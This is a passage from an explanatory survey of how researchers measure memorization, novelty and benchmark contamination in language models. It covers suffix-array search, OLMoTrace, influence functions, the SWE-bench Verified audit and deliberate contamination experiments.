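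However, some of the apparently memorized passages may be templates. Duan and colleagues print two examples: an automatic chat-room message that directs Spanish speakers to another channel, and a blog disclaimer that tells readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Both read like stock text that circulates in many versions. The check for repeats counted only matches of 30 tokens or more, so it would have missed a version with slightly different wording every few lines. Testing each passage on a version of the model saved before it was trained on that passage, as Huang and colleagues did, would help to distinguish memorized passages from templates.

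### Why the average is so low

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced an average of about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it could still recite *Harry Potter*. If the 200,000 books were equally long, a model could reach that average by storing 1,200 of them completely and nothing of the others, or by storing one passage in every 170 from each book. The actual results fall between these extremes. The model stored a few books almost whole, more in part and most hardly at all. At 3.6 bits per parameter, *Harry Potter* would take up about a millionth of the model's capacity.

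Famous books are likely to have many copies and quotations on the web. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their comparison had memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the number of copies matters more than the book's fame. When they planted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, the models memorized both about equally well.

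Llama 3 models memorized more of particular books than Llama 2 models of similar size, even though Llama 3's training corpus was about eight times larger. This is consistent with the result from Wei and colleagues, who kept the number of copies fixed when they enlarged the corpus. A developer who collects more of the web will usually collect more copies of *Harry Potter* too.

We can only guess how many copies of a text Llama 3.1 70B needed in order to memorize it. If only the proportion mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 1,920 copies in Llama 3's corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The true number could be much smaller, because Llama 3.1 70B is almost nine times the size of the largest *Hubble* model and larger models need fewer repetitions.

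### What extraction can establish

Recovering a long, distinctive passage proves that the model has stored it, but failing to recover one proves much less, because the amount recovered depends on the method. Cooper and colleagues covered about 12.5% of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Ahmed and colleagues likewise recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

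Stored text can survive attempts to remove it. In one of Stanford AI Lab's examples, researchers trained a model to forget Shakespeare's first sonnet. When prompted with the opening lines, the model continued with different verse, but when the prompt included more of the poem, it continued with the original.

Neither result shows how the model answers an ordinary question. Extraction tests give the model part of a text and check whether it continues the text, but a user who asks "Who raised Harry Potter?" gives it no text from the book. A model that can recite the first chapter might draw on that chapter to answer, or on one of the many plot summaries in its training data.

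A model may recite an answer even when the question is reworded. Stanford AI Lab reports that when researchers changed the Dursleys to "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model still continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much".

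## How much of what models write already stands in their training data

In extraction tests, researchers take a training passage and see whether a model can continue it. They can also take what a model writes in ordinary use and search its training data for the same words, but only if they have that data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of originality in model-written text, therefore confines its main experiments to models with known training corpora. Most companies keep their training data secret, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

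### Looking up a phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so researchers sort the corpus in advance. Take the text "the cat sat on the mat". It has six suffixes, one starting at each word and running to the end. In alphabetical order they are:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

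The two entries that begin with "the" are now next to each other. To find a phrase, a program compares it alphabetically with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats the process on the other half. About 40 such steps are enough for a trillion tokens. The entries that begin with the phrase form a single block, and the length of the block is the number of times the phrase occurs. Computer scientists call this structure a suffix array. It stores only the position where each suffix starts.

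In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues built suffix arrays for open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. One machine built the index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and it can count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token phrase in the same corpus would take 28 terabytes, nearly three times the size of the index, and would not cover longer phrases. A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), compresses the index and works on raw text instead of tokens.

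Liu and colleagues also used the index as a language model that only looks things up. It finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts whatever came next there. This is about as close to Block's machine as anyone has come in practice. With 360 billion tokens of the Pile as its corpus, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written text that they had checked for overlap with the corpus. The figure rose above 75% when the matching ending was at least 15 tokens long. A version that could look back only four tokens reached 29% overall.

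So a pure lookup model can predict nearly half the tokens in new text, and a language model's success on those tokens is no evidence of anything better than lookup. Most of them seem easy, such as the later parts of "hippopotamus" or the second word of "Trinity College". The lookup model was not very good at recalling facts. It and Meta's Llama 2 models also succeeded on partly different tokens. Even where Llama 2 gave the correct token a very low probability, the lookup model was right more than 20% of the time. If Llama 2 worked by the same kind of lookup, the two should have failed on the same tokens more often, although the lookup model used the Pile, which is not Llama 2's training corpus.

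### One answer, traced

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to whole answers. The tool searches all the data the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo 2 models. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used to turn the model into a chatbot.

The tool finds the longest run of tokens starting at each position in an answer that also occurs in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long runs with unusual words over stock phrases. For each run it keeps, the tool fetches up to ten documents that contain it and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation.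 Processing an answer of about 460 tokens takes four and a half seconds.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models, gives an example in which a tool searches the training data for runs of words from a model's introduction to the singer Celine Dion. The matching runs include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". If the list is exact, no training document has "Eurovision" directly after "Her career took off when she won the 1988", because otherwise the tool would have found a longer run. The model would then have joined two phrases that no training document contains back to back.

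The survey describes the method as a way to identify "memorised content", but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as support for it. Many biographies of singers say that the person's career took off, and a model could easily compose those words without copying them. But a model can only have retrieved Dion's birthplace, whether or not any document used the same words.

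In one example from *OLMoTrace*, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and one line of its solution, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, occurs verbatim in the data from its later training. The line gives the number of ways to choose four things from ten. There are few standard ways to write that calculation, so the match doesn't show that OLMo copied the line, let alone the whole solution.

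### The share of new phrases

Any two long English texts share some phrases, so a count of matches means little without a comparison. Researchers usually compare a model's output with human writing that was not in the training data. For each length *n*, they measure what share of the *n*-token runs in a text are novel, meaning that they never occur in the training data.

In 2021 McCoy and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind, known as RAVEN, on small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that 2–3% of the two-token runs in those models' text were novel, compared with 6% in human text. Longer runs were novel more often in the models' text than in human text.

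Merrill and colleagues repeated the measurement with Pythia 12B and its training corpus, the Pile, which is about 30 times larger. They had the model write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with no prompt. They compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's compilers had finished collecting text.

| Length of run | Novel in Pythia's text | Novel in new human text |
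|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Of the ten-token runs in Pythia's output, 7% had occurred in the Pile, compared with 2% of those in human text. Most of Pythia's text was not a verbatim copy. Many of the long matches were software licences and standard code. One run of 64 tokens, from the Apache licence, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

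The result depends heavily on which human text researchers use for comparison. The Pile includes a held-out portion for testing, but a quarter of the documents sampled from it shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training portion. Pythia's output looked more original than the human text in that held-out portion at every length. Such duplicates may also have affected the RAVEN comparison, although Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the models and corpora.

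The share of novel text also depends on how the model picks its tokens. When Pythia always chose the most probable token, only 69% of its ten-token runs were novel. Model size also mattered. Merrill and colleagues measured, at each position in a text, the longest run of tokens ending there that also appears in the Pile. The average was 4.2 tokens for the 70-million-parameter Pythia, 6.2 for the 12-billion-parameter one, and 4.7 for new human text.

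A more recent comparison found the opposite order. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that human text overlapped most with the reference corpus, models before chat training overlapped less, and chat models least. This held in all five kinds of writing tested, including when overlap was measured as the share of words in matching runs of ten or more. Some of the difference could arise if the corpus held copies of the human texts or quotations from them, which would raise the human score. One of those texts, for example, was a news article about an early SpaceX attempt to land a rocket on a floating platform.

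Text can also be mostly copied and still have high novelty at ten tokens. If a program copies a document and changes every tenth token, every run of ten contains a changed token, so all of them could be novel although 90% of the text is copied. Shorter runs would reveal the copying, since half of the five-token runs would still match. A model could break up long matches in much the same way by putting new names and numbers into a stored problem about eggs.

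*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on stretches of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method because the new names broke the match into short pieces that appear in many programs.

Novel text can still be bad. Merrill and colleagues point out that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" is a novel run. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore takes the harmonic mean of the share of unseen runs of four to six tokens and a quality score from GPT-4o. A text that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets only 0.18.

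### Building a text from snippets of the web

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces of existing web pages, using RedPajama's 900 million English web documents as the reference corpus. For a minimum length *L*, they calculated the share of the text's words that are not in any run of at least *L* words that also appears in the corpus. If a twelve-word sentence begins with seven words that occur together in the corpus and has no other match, this share is 5/12 when *L* is 5 and 12/12 when *L* is 8. They call the sum of these shares over a range of lengths the Creativity Index.

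The study compared human-written book extracts, modern poems and famous speeches with text that models wrote from the same opening sentences. When only exact matches were counted, the index for human text was on average 52% higher than for model text in novels, 31% higher in poems and 115% higher in speeches. Counting close paraphrases as well widened the gap for novels to 102%. Matches for the models' text were concentrated in fewer sources, with the 50 best-matching documents covering about 67% of the words in machine-written novel extracts, compared with 43% in human ones.

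These were professional and often famous writers, so the gap does not show how models compare with people in general. Lu and colleagues had to remove every document that copied or quoted the human texts, because otherwise each text would have matched itself.

The size of the gap also depends on which lengths are counted. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a difference between human and machine-written film plots when it counted lengths from 5 to 7, but almost none when it counted lengths from 5 to 11. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the index, with lengths from 5 to 12.

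GPT-4 was harder for Lu and colleagues to test, because OpenAI had trained it on newer and partly private text. They had three open models write a substitute corpus and compared GPT-4's writing with that. The index for human writing was 30% higher than GPT-4's. This comparison shows that GPT-4 writes like other models, but not that it repeats its training data.

### Matches in meaning

A search for exact words can miss a paraphrase. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning instead. They used a program that turns passages into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. With it, they compared the output of SmolLM and SmolLM2 with the models' full training corpora. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for human text from outside the corpora, so a result of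 1 means that the model's text is as close to its training data as ordinary human writing is.

When SmolLM continued Reddit posts and scientific papers, it scored about 1 on passages of 50 to 500 tokens. SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a text to continue, both models' output was closer to their training data, especially in short passages. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were also closer to the training data than correct answers to general questions. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the small number of ways to write out a valid solution.

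Davydov and colleagues also report that chat training made the models' answers more original, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it lowered the Creativity Index by 30%. Davydov and colleagues tried to exclude mistakes by counting only correct answers, but one of their examples casts doubt on this filter. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, SmolLM2 before chat training answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The chat version warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51, which counts as more novel. The filter accepted both answers, although the chat version's seems to contradict the reference answer, which is that gum passes through.

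Their finding that larger SmolLM2 models are less original has a similar weakness. Before chat training, the larger model solved 394 of the mathematics problems and the smaller one only 40, so the comparison uses a different set of problems for each model, and the smaller model probably solved the easier ones.

### Which documents an answer depends on

A document may have had a large effect on a model's answer even if the two have no words in common, or no effect even if their text matches. The direct way to measure the effect would be to remove the document from the training data, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the change with a method called influence functions.

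Let *f* be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, and L(x) its prediction error on document *x*. Then

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The gradient ∇f is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the answer more probable. Training on *x* moves them in the direction −∇L(x), which reduces the error on that document. If the two directions largely agree, the document supports the answer. H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ reduces the effect of moves that would raise the error on the rest of the training data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, H has about 5 × 10^19 entries, too many to compute in full. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.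 They found that a document's influence falls almost to zero if its key phrases come in the opposite order from those in the question and answer.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how training documents influence a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and had access to the company's private training data. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The factual questions covered topics such as the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical ones involved simple equations, the slope of a line between two points, and short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7.

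They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, although they had chosen these questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For the mathematical questions, they counted a solution even if its steps were spread over several documents, but they found one only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

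The influential documents for the slope questions instead explained how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), and another was an exam question about the formula. For the 35-billion-parameter model, such a document was among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own documents. Ruis and colleagues say the models take "procedural knowledge" from these documents, meaning knowledge of how to reach a solution. A document may convey this knowledge through a formula, a program or a worked example with different numbers.

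This is good evidence against copying, but it is stronger for the sums than for the slopes. For 13 of the 20 sums, Ruis and colleagues found solutions to individual steps elsewhere among the 5 million documents, and these had not been influential. For the slopes and equations, they found solutions to only three steps in total. The absence of those answers from the top 500 is therefore weak evidence, since the sample may have contained few of them.

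The influential answers might also be in training data outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and because a model is unlikely to need rare documents to subtract small numbers. They allow that models may still retrieve answers that occur often enough in training. Their result also doesn't rule out template-filling. A model that had stored the slope formula and put new numbers into it would depend on exactly these documents, though it would still have to do the subtraction and division.

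Researchers disagree about how far to trust the rankings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the approximation and uncertainty over whether training had converged. They also object that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had tested their version by removing influential documents from a model's later training data and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

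*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether such methods rank the documents behind a known fact highest. EK-FAC did best, but on average it found only 53–59% of the right documents. On one task, its score fell from 67% to 22% when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100. So we can be more confident in the broad contrast between facts and mathematics, which rests on many questions, than in any claim that one particular document produced one answer.

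### Performance and frequency in the corpus

Researchers can also check whether a model does better on material that is common in its training data. Merrill and colleagues found that, for runs of more than ten tokens, Pythia's error in predicting the last token was about half as large if the whole run had occurred in the Pile, its training data. The error was also smaller for runs that occurred more often.

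*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) extends this approach to whole tasks. It picks out phrases that are typical of a task, such as translation, and builds a simple statistical model from how often they occur in the corpus. It then ranks the correct test answers twice, first by the probability the simple model gives them and then by the probability the language model gives them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper calls a strong correlation "distributional memorization" and defines generalization as its opposite.

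A weak correlation is weaker evidence of generalization than that definition assumes. A model that assigned probabilities at random would have a correlation near zero and so would count as generalizing very well. A strong correlation is ambiguous too, since questions that are common on the web tend to be easier.

How often a piece of text appears in the training data can affect a test score even when the model has stored none of the questions. In the Pile, the label "a)" occurs about 25 million times and "d)" about 11 million. Many multiple-choice tests count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Merrill and colleagues warn that such a test may partly measure how common the labels are.

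## Test questions that were in the training data

A test score means even less if the training data contained the questions themselves, their answers or close equivalents. Researchers call this contamination.

### How test questions get into a corpus

Researchers publish tests for others to use, and people then copy them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, contain test problems with their official solutions. Many questions were on the web before anyone put them in a test. The problems in SWE-bench, a programming test, come from bug reports on GitHub, where anyone can also read the programmers' fixes. Mathematics tests often reuse competition problems, which people discuss on forums.

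Answers can also leak through text that is worded differently from the test. A textbook may contain the same exercise in different words, and a Spanish translation of an English question gives away the answer while sharing hardly any words with the original. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out that developers now often create rephrased training text on a large scale, which adds more of these equivalents. They also found that the data for one of the last training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, mistakenly contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since corrected this.

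A bigger crawl makes contamination more likely. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a page revealing a particular test question appears on average once per 10 trillion tokens. If such pages are scattered at random, a corpus of *T* trillion tokens contains at least one with probability 1 − e^(−*T*/10). The probability is 10% for one trillion tokens, 78% for the 15 trillion of Llama 3, and 95% for the 30 trillion that Meta used for some versions of Llama 4. The web also changes, so *Infini-gram mini* has a public bulletin on contaminated tests, which its developers plan to update as they index new crawls.

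### Searching for shared words

A developer who has the training data can search it for runs of words from the test. *MixtureVitae* (2025), the report on an open training corpus, describes a typical procedure. A program converts the test questions to lower case, removes very common words, and lists every run of 13 words in the remaining text. It discards exam instructions, other stock phrases, and runs that also occur in the test's practice questions. Then it searches the training data for the runs that are left.

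This search can miss a question if its wording changes slightly. The problem about Maria's eggs ("Maria buys six boxes of twelve eggs and breaks five eggs, so how many are left?") has 16 words and therefore four runs of 13. All four contain "twelve", so a web page that has "a dozen" instead matches none of them. If the program first drops "of", "and", "so", "how" and "are", only 11 words are left, too few for a run of 13.

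Shorter runs would catch more copies but also raise more false alarms, for instance when a question and a web page quote the same encyclopedia article but the page doesn't contain the answer. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) instead uses a search that tolerates replaced, added or missing words. It lists 36 contaminated test items that only this looser search flagged, including one about the difference between direct and alternating current, and gives the results of a check by hand.

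### Questioning the model

Outsiders usually have access to the model but not its training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a method for them that relies on the order of a test's questions. In many tests the order is arbitrary, a property that *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) calls exchangeability. A model that has never seen such a test should give the published order no higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which. Investigators therefore compare the probability the model gives the whole test in its published order with the probabilities it gives many shuffled orders. If the model had not seen the test, the chance of the published order beating 999 random shuffles would be one in 1,000.

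The method worked on test sets of only 1,000 questions and on test sets that appeared just a few times in the training data. An audit that used it on four public models found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to multilingual tests and flagged every model it tried except the base version of Google's Gemma. Some of those flags may be false alarms. One of the tests, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and if the file keeps those questions together, even a model that wasn't trained on it could assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The method can also miss real contamination, because questions that enter the training data one at a time, for example from forum posts, don't appear there in the published order.

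Researchers can also run an extraction test on the questions themselves. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", and it continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power?" and the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often a version of it specialized in mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B, completed a problem exactly when given the first 60%.

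| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though the remaining text lacked the information needed to solve them. It correctly answered 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems, which were newer than the model. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500.

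This method can also raise false alarms, because some endings are easy to guess. Competition problems often end with a stock request such as "Find *m* + *n*". When Wu and colleagues revealed 80% of each problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, and Llama completed three. A model's failure to complete a question proves little, as in other extraction tests.

Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even when its answers were rewarded at random. Wu and colleagues saw the same on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. This conclusion is less secure than their finding that Qwen had memorized the test. The new problems were long sums, which differ from competition problems in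 other ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues themselves attributed much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the format of the prompt.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model that has memorized old questions should do worse on questions written after its training cutoff, but it may also do worse because the newer questions are harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 programming tasks created after its release. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but the tasks come from different collections, so nobody can tell how much. A new question may also be an old one in different words, in which case the comparison would not reveal that the model had memorized the old one.

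Writing a new test to match the old one avoids much of the problem of unequal difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote GSM1k to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having relied on the old ones. The comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty, which the people writing the new problems have to judge.

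### The two faults of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem gives a model a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems, from 12 Python projects, that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports two faults that remained after the engineers' checks.

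The first fault is that some tests reject correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are and has nothing to do with memorization. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three. Because OpenAI picked problems that o3 tended to fail, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500.

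The second fault is contamination, which makes the models look better. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a problem from a snippet of its description. OpenAI concluded that all the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, but published no estimate of how many. GPT-5 could see the fixes while it asked questions, so it could have given hints, and OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for them.

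The two faults reinforce each other, because a model can hardly pass a test that demands an unstated name unless the name was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django software, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added in about version 4.1. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without being trained on such details, the highest score for a model without that training would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the last few points could easily depend on what was in a model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

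*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two further faults that can raise SWE-bench scores without memorization. An analysis of 251 solutions from a GPT-4-based agent found that the bug report already contained the complete fix in 32.67% of cases. A separate study of three systems found that 7.8% of the solutions that passed the tests were wrong.

### Knowing where the bug is

Shortly before OpenAI's audit, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked models which file a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. The models saw the bug report and the project's name but none of its files. They named a correct file for up to 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and for up to 53% of problems from popular projects outside SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues also deleted functions from a file and asked models to rewrite them without a specification. On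 SWE-bench, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original, compared with at most 18% on other programming tests.

Some reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without those cases. Even then, a correct file name doesn't prove memorization. A programmer who knows Django well could guess where it checks usernames without having seen the bug report, and a model that has read Django's code might do the same. The 53% on outside projects presumably includes many such guesses. The extra 23 points could come from memorized bug reports or from greater familiarity with the 12 projects.

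Chen and colleagues graded what models recalled of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each problem's description piece by piece and compared the model's replies with the hidden solution. Every model they studied showed specific recall for more than 65% of the problems, but the lowest grade of recall covers file and function names, which a model might have guessed. For more than 18% of the problems, the models recalled part of the fix or of the tests, which is much harder to guess.

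Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by changing the names of files and functions, the order of the code and some of its wording, while keeping what the programs do. GPT-5.4-mini's score dropped from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Changing names lowered scores the most, and rewording the bug report hardly lowered them.

Strange names might make any code harder to work with, whether or not a model has seen it before. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks as well, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This is weak evidence that familiarity caused the drop on the older tasks, because a drop in the same proportion would have been only four or five of the 19.

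### Equivalent questions in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, their term for items that set the same task as a test question, or a more general one, in different words. Anyone who learns to solve such an item can also solve the test question. They searched 1% of the main training text and all the data from the later training stages. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates.

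Every question in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that you would expect to find in any large collection of code. A student who had practised it wouldn't be accused of cheating. It matters more whether training on such exercises makes a model better at programming or only better at the test.

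Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves and on a related test. With MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves but stayed at about 29% on TrueDetective, which is made from detective stories. They call this "shallow generalization" because the gains extend to new questions in the same test but not to similar questions elsewhere. They acknowledge that the evidence that the gains don't extend to other tests is weak, because guessing would score 24% on TrueDetective and the test may be too hard for Olmo to show improvement. Training on duplicates from MBPP, a programming test, did raise accuracy on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

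The MuSR result also shows a weakness in twin benchmarks such as GSM1k. After training on exact copies of half the MuSR questions, the model scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the half it had not seen. Its scores on MuSR and a newly written twin would probably have been almost the same, even though the training had added more than 20 points.

Those experiments used a high concentration of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given question. They then repeated the MuSR experiment at that rate, putting four duplicates of each of 125 questions into a set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the score of the version trained on clean data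 fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

### How much a score rises, and for how long

The most direct way to measure score inflation is to contaminate a model on purpose. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven tests, and held out other questions from the same tests for comparison. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the table shows the percentage the models got right.

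| Parameters | Questions not in the data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

These models saw about 20 tokens for each parameter, an amount once considered ideal. Developers now train for much longer, and Bordt and colleagues found that longer training can erase the advantage. When they trained the smaller model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies of a question no longer made a detectable difference. In another run, they inserted the copies early and continued with new text until the model had seen five times the 20-token amount. By then, even questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. Forgetting depended on new text and stalled when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

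They also inserted four copies of each of four tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of this gain disappeared during the first 13% of the remaining training. Forgetting takes longer in bigger models. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about six times as many tokens to forget as a 1-billion-parameter one, roughly the ratio of their sizes.

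So the timing of the exposure matters as well as the number of copies. *Hubble* reports a consistent result from planting text early or late in training. A test question in an ordinary web page near the beginning of a long training run may well leave no trace. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data were a greater risk because they came in one of the final stages, with little training afterward to make the model forget them.

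Contamination works differently when a model has to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with up to 344 million parameters on web text plus copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum.

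A memorized solution is fragile because one wrong token can derail it. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution without an error 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Random sampling makes wrong tokens more likely, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it hurt memorized answers most. Compared with always choosing the most probable token, ordinary random sampling roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

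All these models are small by current standards. For a full-sized model, Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's own estimates that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 on PiQA, two tests of common sense.

### Correcting a score

Let *S* be a model's overall score, *c* the share of questions that were contaminated, *A* its accuracy on those and *B* its accuracy on the rest. Then S = cA + (1 − c)B, and so

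B = (S − cA) / (1 − c)

DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose that the 18% of problems for which models recalled part of the fix or the tests were the contaminated ones, and that DeepSeek solved all of them. Its accuracy on the rest would then be (0.728 − 0.18)/0.82, or 66.8%. If all 65% with any sign of recall were contaminated, the same sum would give 22.3%. The result also depends on how much the contamination helped:

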